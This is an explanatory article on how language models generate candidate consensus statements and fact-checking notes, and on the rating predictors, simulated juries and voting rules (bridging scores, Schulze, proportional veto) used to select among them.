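# Using language models to search for statements that opposing groups will approve

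## How searching for a widely approved statement works

Researchers can use language models to search for a short text that people on opposite sides of a dispute would accept. One model writes dozens of versions, a second model predicts how different people would rate each one, and the method selects the version with the best combined predicted rating. Researchers have applied it mainly to fact-checking notes under social media posts and to short statements of common ground for groups whose members disagree about a political question.

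*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, preprint 2024, final version 2025) gives an example from fact-checking. An account on X (formerly Twitter) posted as breaking news that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if he won re-election. Volunteers had proposed three notes to go under the post. The first said that a president has no authority to cancel debt, and linked to a news report on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against student loan forgiveness. The second opened with "He's not going to do it", pointed out that Biden was already president, and gave "Commonsense.com" as its source. The third did not mention the president's powers and linked to a story about a plan to ban medical debt from credit reports. None had won enough support for X to display it.

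The search produced a note that combines the first and third notes. It says that Biden cannot cancel medical debt on his own authority, as the student loan ruling indicates, but that his administration is working to keep medical debt off credit reports. This includes the correction for Biden's critics and the real policy closest to the rumour for his supporters, without the second note's sarcasm.

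### Community Notes

The volunteers in this example belong to Community Notes, the fact-checking system that Twitter launched in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Anyone with a verified phone number, a clean record and at least six months of activity on X can join. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) explains that newcomers start by rating other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They earn the right to write notes once their ratings have matched the system's eventual verdicts often enough. Only contributors can see a new note unless it gains what X calls helpful status, in which case the public sees it under the post.

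In the pilot, helpful status went to the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, and contributors tended to approve of notes by people from their own political camp. The system now uses an algorithm that infers each rater's place on a spectrum of opinion from their past ratings, and it grants helpful status only to notes that raters from opposing ends find helpful. A score that rewards this kind of agreement is a *bridging score*. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026), Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have all adopted or piloted systems on the same model.

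Most of the notes that volunteers write are never shown to readers. According to a 2024 figure from De and colleagues, 91% of posts with a proposed note had no note on display. More recent counts are by note, not by post. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* gives success rates of 8.9% for notes by people and 18.0% for notes by AI systems from September 2025 to March 2026, or a little under 10% of all 423,915 notes. Counting by note gives a lower success rate than counting by post, because several people may write notes on one post and only one of them has to succeed. The 91% may be somewhat high. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 233,908 posts up to July 2024, with 43,782 notes that were displayed. Even if each of those notes was on a different post, about 81% of the posts would have had none, so the true share in that dataset is somewhere above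 81%.

Some of the failed notes are wrong or unnecessary. De and colleagues suggest two causes for the rest, and the medical-debt notes illustrate both. One-sided or quarrelsome notes split the raters by camp, and useful facts are often scattered across several incomplete notes. A better-written note could fix both problems, but not a shortage of raters, which is also common. In June 2026, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, found that 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than the ten ratings that a note needs in practice to earn helpful status. The search therefore addresses only part of the 91%, and nobody has measured how large that part is.

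### Generate, predict, combine, choose

For each post, De and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 100 combined notes, called *candidate statements*, which together form the *candidate pool*. The prompt contained the post, some of the existing notes, the ratings and descriptive tags that contributors had given them, and an instruction to write something compelling to a diverse set of raters. The researchers changed which notes they included and in what order from one request to the next, to make the candidates more varied. In the medical-debt example, a candidate built from the first two notes would only correct the post, while one built from the third alone would barely contradict it. Three notes allow only fifteen different selections and orderings, though, so with so few notes much of the variety has to come from randomness in the model's writing.

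The next step needs a *rating predictor*, a model that estimates how a given person would judge a given text. De and colleagues call theirs a personalized helpfulness model, and they trained it on 2.1 million real Community Notes ratings. It takes a numerical encoding of the post and the candidate, plus two numbers, based on one rater's history, that summarise how readily that person finds notes helpful and where they sit on the spectrum of opinion. It outputs three probabilities. For one rater and one version of the medical-debt note, they might be 60% for "helpful", 25% for "somewhat helpful" and 15% for "not helpful". The program then draws a single rating at random according to those probabilities. If it always took the most likely rating, it would treat a 60% chance of "helpful" as a certainty, and the scores would come out too high.

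One predicted rating is of little use, so the program predicts ratings for a random sample of everyone in the Community Notes records. This sample is called a *simulated jury*. The raters are real people, but the program predicts their ratings without asking them.

An *aggregation rule* turns the jury's predicted ratings into one score per candidate, and the choice of rule can change the winner. Suppose a jury of ten has seven members from one political camp and three from the other. Candidate A has the approval of all seven in the larger camp and nobody in the smaller one, while candidate B has the approval of four in the larger camp and two in the smaller. A wins a headcount by seven votes to six. But B wins if the rule gives the two camps equal weight, because its average approval across the camps is 62% (57% and 67%) and A's is 50% (100% and 0%). De and colleagues used the rule that Community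 Notes applies to human ratings, which also favours approval from both camps. This suits their aim, because a note that did well under another rule might still fail on X.

The last step is to keep the candidate with the highest score, which is called *best-of-N selection*, where N is the number of candidates. Let s₁, …, s_N be the candidates, rᵢ(s) the predicted rating of candidate s by juror i, m the number of jurors and A the aggregation rule. The winner is the candidate s with the largest A(r₁(s), …, rₘ(s)). Adding candidates never lowers the highest predicted score, but it can lower real approval. Real approval rises only if the predictor is right about the texts it scores highest, and the search selects from those texts, including any that the predictor overrates.

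De and colleagues also remove candidates that break certain rules, even if the jury would like them. A language model checks each candidate for slanted wording, speculation and opinion. Simpler tests exclude any candidate that contains a broken link or a link that was not in the volunteers' notes, or that exceeds 280 characters, not counting links. No step establishes whether the claims are true. This matters a little in the medical-debt case, where the Court had ruled on student loans and one volunteer inferred that the ruling extended to medical debt. The winning note repeats that inference with the words "as indicated by". A note that both sides accept can still contain an error that neither side noticed, and the original volunteers and the people who rate the result have to catch it.

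### Statements for a group that has written down its opinions

The same four steps can help a small group settle a question. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) recruited people in Britain, put them in groups of four or five, and asked each person to write a short paragraph on a question such as whether to renationalise the railways. A language model used the group's paragraphs to write 16 candidate statements. A rating predictor estimated how much each member would agree with each candidate, and an aggregation rule combined the estimates to select one statement, which the members then read and rated.

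An algorithm can infer a Community Notes rater's viewpoint from past ratings, but the members of these groups were new to the researchers, so the predictor worked from the paragraph each member had just written. The jury here consists of the people who will read the statement, whereas in fact-checking it stands in for a large crowd of strangers who may or may not rate the note. The researchers could therefore compare the predictions with members' actual responses within the same session. The definition of success is also looser, because the rule does not refer to political camps. It can maximise the average predicted agreement, the agreement of the least satisfied member, or something in between.

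One published example is a statement about speed limits, based on the opinions of three participants. The first thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones reduced and better enforced. The second wanted limits lowered to reduce pollution, fuel use and road deaths. The third thought the current limits were mostly right and liked the lower ones around schools. The chosen statement was that current limits are appropriate, that enforcement near schools should be stricter, and that people need more education about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. This is a sensible compromise but an uneven one, because it includes two of the second participant's concerns but supports keeping the limits that participant wanted lowered.

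### Choosing a text or changing the writer

Best-of-N selection does not change the language model that writes the candidates. Developers can instead use the predicted score to train the model, for example through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights until it tends to produce high-scoring texts at the first attempt. Both approaches favour whatever the predictor scores highly. Training takes a lot of computation once and little afterwards, while selection has to generate and score the full pool every time. With 16 candidates and five group members, a single statement requires 16 texts and 80 predictions.

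Selection is easy to redirect. Bakker and colleagues could switch from favoring the average group member to favoring the least satisfied one by re-sorting the same pool of candidates, without retraining. They cite earlier work in which selection performed as well as reinforcement learning or better. They also trained the model that writes the candidates, using candidates that participants had rated high in quality. They ignored the agreement ratings because a model trained to produce only agreeable positions would have given the later selection less to choose from. However, if no candidate in the pool could satisfy both sides, selection still returns the least bad one.

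In practice, developers mix the two approaches. The largest AI note writer on X uses two models, only one of which its developers trained on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues report that it takes up to three drafts from each model and keeps those with the higher scores from a single classifier, without using a simulated jury.

### Where the method came from

The method grew out of work on social media and research on group decisions. In 2022 Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter published the bridging algorithm behind Birdwatch, which provided a working score for approval across camps, though people still wrote every note. The same year Bakker and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, combined writing, prediction and selection in one procedure for small groups. In 2023 Fish and colleagues brought in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, and used language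 models to find a short list of statements that would together represent a whole population. In October 2024 a Google DeepMind team that included several people from Bakker's 2022 paper published the Habermas Machine, which had group members criticise the winning statement and then searched again. At about the same time, De and colleagues, including Bakker and a member of the Community Notes team, applied the method to fact-checking. X admitted its first AI note writer in September 2025 and added Collaborative Notes in February 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes these as drafts by a language model that contributors rate and the model then revises. Human raters still decide which of these notes the public sees.

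## Deciding what counts as approval across groups

In the jury of ten described above, one note won by headcount and another won when the two camps had equal weight. Designers can choose from many other rules, which differ in whether they require a numerical approval score from each person or only a ranking, and in whether they use each person's position in a political dispute.

### Averages, products and minimums

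Bakker and colleagues took their rules from welfare economics, where a *social welfare function* turns the utilities of individuals into one number for the group. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the predicted agreement of the n group members with a candidate. Bakker and colleagues score the candidate as

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

where α, which is zero or more, sets how much the designer dislikes inequality. At α = 0 the score is the ordinary mean. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so its limit takes over, which is the nth root of the product of the ratings. As α grows without bound, the score approaches the lowest single rating, so the rule looks only at the least satisfied member.

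Suppose three people rate two statements on a seven-point scale. The first gets 7, 7 and 2, and the second gets 5, 5 and 5. The first has the higher mean (5.33 against 5), but the second has the higher product (125 against 98) and the higher minimum (5 against 2). The ranking switches at an α just under 0.5, so even a mild dislike of inequality reverses the result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same point about the product, which ranks broad approval above an outcome that pleases one group at another's expense, even when the totals are equal.

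The product and the minimum require stronger assumptions about the ratings than the mean does. Adding 10 to every rating in the example reverses the product's ranking, because 17 × 17 × 12 is 3,468 and 15 × 15 × 15 is 3,375. The minimum fails if people use the scale differently. If the third person's 2 means what other people mean by 5, the minimum protects someone who isn't dissatisfied. Bakker and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that members' scores are comparable.

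### Why changing the function made no difference

Bakker and colleagues tested whether people would notice the choice of rule. They used the same language model to write the candidates, selected winners by the mean, the product and the minimum, and had group members rate the winners. The statements selected by the mean should have had the highest average ratings, and those selected by the minimum should have had the highest ratings from the least satisfied member. The results showed neither pattern. In the only comparison that differed reliably from chance, the least satisfied member rated the mean's choices higher than the minimum's, the opposite of what was expected. That result could easily be luck, because there were nine comparisons (three pairs of rules on three measures).

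The researchers' explanation is that selecting by the mean already raised the lowest rating, so the rules tended to reward the same statements. This is plausible for such small groups. In a group of four, one very low rating can pull the average down a long way, and a model that writes compromises will seldom produce a statement that three people love and the fourth hates. Also, nobody disagreed with the rest of the group to begin with on about half of the questions in the study's main evaluation.

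The training of the rating predictor may also have contributed. The predictor was trained to predict which of two statements a person preferred, using pairs that the same person had rated. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores would not change any of those predictions, so the training does little to put different people's scores on a common scale. Such a constant doesn't affect which candidate has the highest mean, because it raises every candidate's total equally. But it can change which member has the lowest score, so using the minimum may have protected the wrong member.

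*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reviews a theoretical result about a similar loss of information. If each person makes only one comparison between two texts, no method can distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Bakker and colleagues collected six ratings per person on each question, but they reduced the ratings to comparisons before training. Their null result is therefore weak evidence that the rule is unimportant. A fairer test would need groups that are more divided, a wider range of candidates and a predictor whose scores mean the same thing for everyone.

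### The Community Notes formula

Unlike these functions, a bridging score takes into account who usually disagrees with whom. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains that designers can fix the opposing groups in advance or learn them from data. Community Notes learns from data, but it places raters along a continuous line instead of sorting them into groups.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict the rating that rater u gives note n as

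rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The baseline μ reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater term iᵤ reflects how generous this rater is. The viewpoints fᵤ and fₙ are positions on the line. Their product is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions, so it accounts for approval that comes from political sympathy. The note term iₙ captures the remaining approval and serves as the note's score. The program's only input is a table of who rated which note, with 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It adjusts the baseline, the rater and note terms, and the viewpoints until its predictions fit the table as closely as possible.

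Take a note with 80 raters on one side, all of whom find it helpful, and 20 on the other, of whom four find it helpful and sixteen do not. The first side's average is 1.0 and the second's is 0.2. The raw mean is 0.84, which mostly reflects who turned up. To keep the sums short, fix the raters' viewpoints at +1 and −1 and set the baseline and rater terms to zero. The model then has to satisfy two equations:

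- iₙ + fₙ = 1.0 for the first side
- iₙ − fₙ = 0.2 for the second side

Adding them gives iₙ = 0.6, and so fₙ = 0.4. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe iₙ another way, as the average rating after subtracting the viewpoint product from each one. Here, the subtraction turns both the enthusiasts' 1.0 and the sceptics' 0.2 into 0.6.

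The note would still score 0.6 with 50 raters on each side, or with 20 enthusiasts and 80 sceptics, although the raw mean in the second case would be 0.36. The formula corrects for a lopsided pool of raters, but it does not require each side to approve. In this example 0.6 is the average of the two sides' averages, so high ratings on one side offset low ratings on the other. A rule that took the lower of the two averages would have given the note 0.2. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) therefore overstates what the formula itself does when it describes the threshold for display as ensuring high predicted ratings in both camps.

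The 2022 version gave a note helpful status only if its note term was at least 0.40. The note in the simplified example passes, but in a real fit the baseline accounts for part of every rating. A baseline of 0.2 would leave the note term at 0.4, exactly the minimum.

The model also uses *regularization*, a penalty on large values that stops it from fitting a handful of ratings with extreme numbers. Suppose only the 80 enthusiasts had rated the note. That would leave one equation, iₙ + fₙ = 1.0, which has infinitely many solutions, so the ratings would be consistent with either an excellent note or a partisan one. Wojcik and colleagues penalise the square of the note term five times as heavily as the square of a viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03), so the solution with the smallest penalty is mostly partisan, with a viewpoint of about 0.83 and a note term of about 0.17. That note term is too low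 for the note to be displayed, however many enthusiasts rate it.

When the 20 sceptics rate the note, 16 of them reject it, yet its score rises to about 0.5 if the penalty applies to every rating, or 0.6 if it applies once per note. The score rises because the sceptics' average rating of 0.2 is much higher than the model predicted. So the penalty means a note needs ratings from both sides to score well, but those ratings need not be favourable.

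The 2022 system also fitted its model twice. After the first run, it dropped raters who had matched fewer than 66% of the provisional verdicts, along with those whose own notes had scored poorly. This removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. According to Goyal and colleagues, the model also treats new partisan raters as neutral, because regularization keeps a rater's estimated viewpoint near zero until they have submitted enough ratings.

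There is some evidence here, unlike in the small-group study, that the rule changes what people think of the selected statements. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch, and compared notes selected by the formula with notes selected by simpler rules, including one that required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". Democrats found the formula's notes about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about ten points more. The researchers had used that survey wave to choose among candidate algorithms, so these results probably overstate the formula's advantage somewhat. Approval was also uneven, with nearly 80% of Democrats finding the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

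A single dimension of opinion cannot represent every division. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second dimension barely improved the predictions, reducing the typical error from 0.076 to 0.073. That is a reasonable case for keeping the model simple, but a one-dimensional model does not protect a minority whose objections do not follow the main political divide.

### Ranked votes and near-duplicates

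The Habermas Machine converts predicted agreement into a ranking of the candidate statements for each member and then holds an election. It uses neither welfare functions nor camps, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts it with bridging systems on this point. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the machine's two stages. In the first, the program writes 16 statements, predicts how each member would rank them and keeps one winner. It does this four times. In the second, the members rank the four winners themselves. Both stages use the *Schulze method* to choose a winner from the rankings.

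Rankings remove the need to compare one person's rating of 5 with another's, and they limit what a member can gain by exaggerating, but they don't record how strongly people feel. *Optimal Voting* (2026) shows that, for any given welfare function, the best voting rule on average picks the candidate with the highest expected welfare given the rankings. The choice of rule therefore depends on the welfare function, so a designer who adopts a ranked vote is still deciding, less visibly, how much weight to give unhappy members.

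The Schulze method starts from majorities between pairs of statements. A statement that beats every other is the *Condorcet winner*, and it wins. If there is none, the majorities may form a cycle. Suppose that four members rank three statements in the order A, B, C, three choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (2026) explains that the method measures how strongly one statement defeats another through chains of majorities, where a chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. A reaches C through B with strength 6, while C reaches A with strength 5. A also reaches B with strength 6, while B reaches A through C with strength 5. A therefore wins, which in effect sets aside the narrowest majority, the 5 to 4 preference for C over A.

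The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method because it is *clone-proof*, which means that adding a copy of a statement cannot change the outcome for the others. A language model that writes 16 compromises from the same five opinions will produce several that differ by a few words, and many voting rules handle these badly. Under plurality, where the statement with the most first choices wins, near-copies split their supporters' votes. Under the Borda count, which gives a statement one point for each statement ranked below it, near-copies can help each other. If three people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins by 3 points to 2. If a near-copy of B is then added and everyone ranks it just below B, B wins by 7 points to 6, even though no one has changed their mind about A and B. Under Schulze, A wins with or without the near-copy.

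### A veto in proportion to numbers

Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze method is unsuited to finding common ground because it lets a bare majority override everyone else. They imagine a pool of 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one statement that insults a minority, which a slight majority prefers. The method is clone-proof, meaning that near-duplicates don't sway the result, so it treats the 99 statements much as it would treat one. The insult wins even though 99% of the pool is inoffensive. The protection against near-duplicates also fails easily, since it covers only statements that every voter ranks side by side.

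The builders found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements in their experiments. Chooi and colleagues accept that this holds on average, but they want a guarantee for every group. They take it from the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition with a share t of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 1 − t of the pool. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. A coalition of 30% must therefore agree on more than 70% of the pool to block a statement, while a coalition of 80% must agree on more than 20%. The rule covers every possible coalition, so it needs no list of camps.

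Suppose 51 of 100 voters prefer the insult to every neutral statement, and the other 49 prefer every neutral statement to the insult. To block the insult, the 49 must all prefer more than 51% of the pool to it. They prefer 99% of the pool, so they can block it, and any two of them would be enough. The 51 can't block a neutral statement, because they would all have to prefer more than 49% of the pool to it, and they prefer only the insult.

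*Critical epsilon* measures how far a statement falls outside the core. It is the smallest amount ε ≥ 0 that must be added to the share of the pool each coalition needs so that no coalition blocks the statement. Lower is better. It is zero for a statement in the core and 0.99 − 0.51, or 0.48, for the insult.

A finite pool always contains at least one statement in the core, and a simple procedure finds one. It starts with one more statement than there are voters, and each voter in turn deletes the remaining statement they like least. The statement that survives is in the core. If k of the n voters wanted to block it, they would need a large enough share of the statements that all k prefer to it. But the survivor was available at every turn, so each of the k voters deleted a statement they liked less. Excluding those k statements and the survivor itself leaves at most n − k of the n + 1 statements,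 which is less than the share they need. When the pool is a sample of everything a model might write, the guarantee becomes approximate, and tightening it takes many more statements.

Chooi and colleagues compared voting rules by having a language model simulate 100 invented voters on each of six political topics. The model wrote a statement for each voter and ranked all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. The researchers then drew 20 voters and 20 statements at random, used each rule to choose a winner from that sample, and computed the winner's critical epsilon against all 100 voters and all 100 statements. They did this 40 times per topic. Veto-by-Consumption is a version of the deletion procedure in which all voters gradually delete their least favourite statements at the same time, so nobody gains from going first. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the statement with the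 fewest first choices. The table gives the mean critical epsilon for abortion, one of the three more polarising topics, and for trust in institutions, one of the three less polarising ones.

| Rule | Abortion | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Veto-by-Consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0033 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0050 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.0072 |
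| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0128 |

Veto-by-Consumption predictably came first, because it aims at exactly what critical epsilon measures. Plurality's result is more telling, since it did worse than a random pick. A statement can have more keen supporters than any other and still be ranked near the bottom by a large minority. Schulze did far better than its critics' example might suggest. Its 0.0108 means that the strongest objecting coalition was on average about one percentage point past its entitlement, compared with 48 points for the insult. The five voting rules ranked in the same order on collections of real preference data.

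Chooi and colleagues suggest Borda as a practical compromise because it is easy to compute and explain and came second throughout. Using it in a search calls for some caution, because their statements came from 100 different invented people, whereas a model that writes 16 compromises for one group produces near-copies that can change the result of a Borda count.

Language models also wrote common-ground statements themselves, and with a broad mix of voters, a single draft did as well as some searches. On abortion, a model that knew only the topic scored 0.0103, about the same as Schulze choosing among 20 statements, and one that saw the 20 statements and their rankings scored 0.0030. When all the invented voters were conservatives, the model that knew only the topic scored 0.2775 on abortion. Adding descriptions of the voters improved this only to 0.1065, while Veto-by-Consumption scored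 0.0013. A careful vote helped most when the group differed from the public that the model wrote for by default.

The veto core also depends on where the candidate statements come from. If the earlier example is reversed, so that the model writes 99 insults and one neutral statement, the 49 objectors agree on only 1% of the pool and cannot block any statement. The majority can block the neutral statement if it prefers all the insults. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must find the source of the candidates broadly acceptable. They suggest using a model chosen or trained for neutrality, or statements written from the viewpoints of randomly drawn voters, as in their own experiment.

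## Predicting how each rater will respond

Every rule above depends on how each person would judge each candidate, and a search gets almost all of these judgments from a rating predictor. Of the two main designs, the one for Community Notes represents each rater as two numbers, and the one for small groups represents each rater as a written opinion.

### A rater as two numbers

The Community Notes predictor takes 1,026 numbers as input. An OpenAI embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, turns the post into 512 numbers and the note into another 512. The other two are the rater's leniency iᵤ and viewpoint fᵤ.

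A neural network with ten layers, each smaller than the last, turns these inputs into probabilities for the three possible ratings. De and colleagues also tried simpler models, including logistic regression, but they did worse. Logistic regression is limited here because it adds up separate contributions from the note and the rater. A rater's viewpoint can make that person more or less generous towards every note, but it can't make a conservative prefer one note and a progressive prefer another. A network can learn that the effect of a note's slant depends on who is reading. The product fᵤ × fₙ in the Community Notes formula also captures this dependence, but the formula can place a note on the line only after people have rated it. The network works from the text, so it can score a note that nobody has seen.

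The 2.1 million ratings all concerned English-language notes and dated from 2023 or later. The researchers trained the network on the oldest 80%, used the next 10% to help choose its settings, and tested it on the newest 10%. If a note had ratings in more than one period, they removed it from the later one, so the test contained only notes that were new to the network. A random split would have made the task much easier, because ratings of the same note would have appeared in both the training and test data, and the network could have memorised how popular each note was.

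On the test ratings, the network reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.85. Given one random case that the rater marked "helpful" and one that the rater marked something else, the AUC is the chance that the network gave the first a higher probability of "helpful". Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. With three possible ratings, researchers usually compute an AUC for each and average them.

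An AUC of 0.85 is good, but it measures a different task from the search, which has to rank many versions of a note on a single post. Most of the random pairs behind the AUC involve different people rating different notes on different posts, so the network can raise its score by detecting that one rater approves of nearly everything or that one note is plainly bad. Any network that describes raters only by leniency and viewpoint will also make identical predictions for every note when two people share those two numbers, even if one of them is a nurse and the note is about vaccines.

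### Why the jury's ratings are drawn at random

The simulated jury uses the three probabilities directly, so they need to be *calibrated*, which means that across all the cases where the network puts "helpful" at 70%, raters should choose "helpful" about 70% of the time. De and colleagues plotted predicted probabilities against observed frequencies and found that the two were close for all three ratings.

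Always taking the most likely rating inflates the scores and hides differences between candidates. Suppose every juror has a 55% chance of finding candidate A helpful and a 90% chance of finding candidate B helpful. Taking the most likely rating gives both candidates unanimous approval, which scores around 0.6 in the Community Notes formula, so the search can't rank B above A. Drawing each rating at random according to its probability gives A about 55 approvals per 100 jurors and B about 90. When De and colleagues compared predicted scores with notes' actual scores, random draws cut the average error from 0.16 to 0.09. That error is still large relative to the display threshold of 0.40, so a note with a predicted score of 0.45 could easily end up hidden.

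The program could avoid some of the remaining error by using each juror's expected rating instead of drawing one at random. If "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, the juror in the medical-debt example, with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, has an expected rating of 0.725. The last step of the scoring holds the jurors' own numbers fixed and finds the note's score by least squares, which amounts to taking a weighted sum of the ratings. Expected ratings would therefore give the same score that random draws give on average, without the random variation. In a jury of 100 people like this one, that variation typically moves the average rating by about 0.04, which may be more than the gap between two good candidates.

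Calibration can also look fine overall while the predictions for each camp are wrong. For example, the network might give everyone a 60% chance of approving a note when the true figures are 75% in one camp and 45% in an equally large one. The errors cancel, so the calibration plot looks perfect. The Community Notes score would still be nearly right, because it averages the two camps in a case like this, but a rule based on the less satisfied camp would use 60% instead of 45%. De and colleagues checked calibration for each rating, but not for each camp.

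### How often the jury finds the best note

De and colleagues then tested the jury as a whole. They used a simulated jury to score each of 2,000 notes from the test period, and counted how often the note it scored highest on a post also had the highest real Community Notes score.

| Notes on the post | Jury picked the best note | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Three | 0.73 | 0.33 |
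| More than three | 0.49 | 0.25 or less |
| All posts | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The test is strict in that it counts a near miss as a failure, even though picking the wrong note does little harm when two notes have almost the same real score. The real scores are also noisy, so even a perfect predictor would score below 1.

In another way, the test is too easy. The notes that volunteers write on one post differ a lot, and the predictor gets credit for rejecting a sarcastic note with no source, for example. One language model writes all 100 notes in a candidate pool from the same few volunteer notes, so they are probably much harder to tell apart. The test contains no ratings of such notes.

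Raters may also judge AI writing by different cues than human writing. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field study of AI-written notes on X, found that human-written notes with more citations got higher ratings, but the number of citations made almost no difference for AI-written notes. De and colleagues trained their network on ratings from before X admitted AI writers. If it learned that more citations go with approval, it may favour AI-written candidates with more citations even though raters barely respond to them.

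### A rater as a paragraph

Bakker and colleagues started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and added a final layer that outputs a single score. The model takes the question, one person's written opinion and one candidate statement, and the score predicts how strongly that person would agree with the statement.

The model learns from pairs of statements. If rₐ and r_b are its scores for statements a and b, the standard formula for the probability that the person prefers a is

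P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rₐ − r_b))

Equal scores give a 50% predicted chance that the person prefers a, and a one-point lead for a gives 73%. When the person preferred a, training raises rₐ and lowers r_b, and it changes them most when the model had confidently predicted b.

Each participant's six ratings make up to fifteen pairs. Bakker and colleagues discarded pairs whose ratings were no more than one point apart on the seven-point scale. This made the model more accurate even on a test set that included the close pairs, presumably because a one-point gap is often noise. They also had everyone rate every statement twice and dropped people whose two sets of ratings disagreed too much, which removed about a third of the participants. After both steps, 10,434 pairs remained. Dropping inconsistent raters is sensible for training, but a group in real use will include people with wavering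 views, and the search will have to predict their ratings too.

The finished predictor beat six crude rules, such as always choosing the longer statement or the one that shared the most words with the person's opinion. The second round of data collection added 57% more pairs of the same kind but increased accuracy by only about 1%.

The Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), kept this design with a few changes. It worked from opinions that averaged 65 words. Each participant ranked four statements, and the predictor learned from the six pairs in each ranking. The predictor was also far smaller, with 1.4 billion parameters.

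The two designs suit different settings partly because they need different amounts of computation. With a paragraph for each rater, a language model has to run once for each pair of rater and candidate, which is manageable for five people and 16 candidates. The Community Notes design computes the 512 numbers for a candidate once, and each additional juror then needs only a pass through a small network. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) combines elements of both. One language model reads a person's past ratings and writes a short description of their values, and a second model predicts new ratings from that description.

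### Predictors that need no training

A cheaper option is to ask a general-purpose language model how a person would respond. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4o, using an abortion survey they ran with 100 US residents in August 2024. They gave the model one person's written answers and ratings of four statements, with reasons, and asked it to predict that person's rating of a fifth on a scale from 0 to 6. Like the Community Notes predictor, GPT-4o gives a probability for each possible rating, and the researchers took the expected value. Across all people and statements, the average error was 0.93 points.

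When two of these predictions had different true ratings, GPT-4o ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time. Fish and colleagues also checked whether it was only separating popular statements from unpopular ones. It ordered 87.4% of pairs correctly when the same person had rated two statements, and 83.3% when two people had rated the same statement. A predictor that ignored the person would score 50% on the second comparison, so GPT-4o must have been using what people had told it.

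The model had a lot of writing from each person to use, though. People spent a median of 26 minutes writing, while Bakker and colleagues allowed five minutes. The five statements also took distinct positions on abortion. Mistakes were rare when the true ratings of two statements differed by more than one step, and more common when they differed by one. A pool of similar compromises is likely to contain many pairs with ratings only one step apart.

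Another method doesn't ask the model for a rating at all. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can give it a person's opinion and measure how probable it finds a candidate statement as a paraphrase. For a statement of M tokens a₁, …, a_M, the score is

s = (1/M) × [log p(a₁ | opinion) + … + log p(a_M | opinion, a₁, …, a_M₋₁)]

Dividing by M avoids penalizing statements for being long. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, tested this score using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements. The scores correlated with the ratings, more strongly when the model received more of each opinion, but the researchers call the correlation "somewhat low" even with the full text. A paraphrase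 score is an odd measure of approval because people often agree with things they would never have written, and a compromise has to include other people's points, which make it a worse paraphrase of any one opinion.

The Habermas Machine team compared both shortcuts with their trained predictor. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on LessWrong that covers the paper's supplement, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro rank candidates once by likelihood and once by asking it directly. Gemini did better than chance both times, but the 1.4-billion-parameter predictor did significantly better. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a 2024 model, and it worked from one short opinion, without the ratings and long answers in the abortion study. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with a current model, so it's unclear whether training a small predictor is still worthwhile.

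*The signal is the ceiling* (2026) provides more recent but indirect evidence. It used language models to predict fans' ratings of an experience from their own written comments. A better prompt helped somewhat, but the newer GPT-5.2 did worse on every measure than GPT-4.1 with a customised prompt. All four set-ups predicted ratings that were 0.83 to 1.18 points too low on average.

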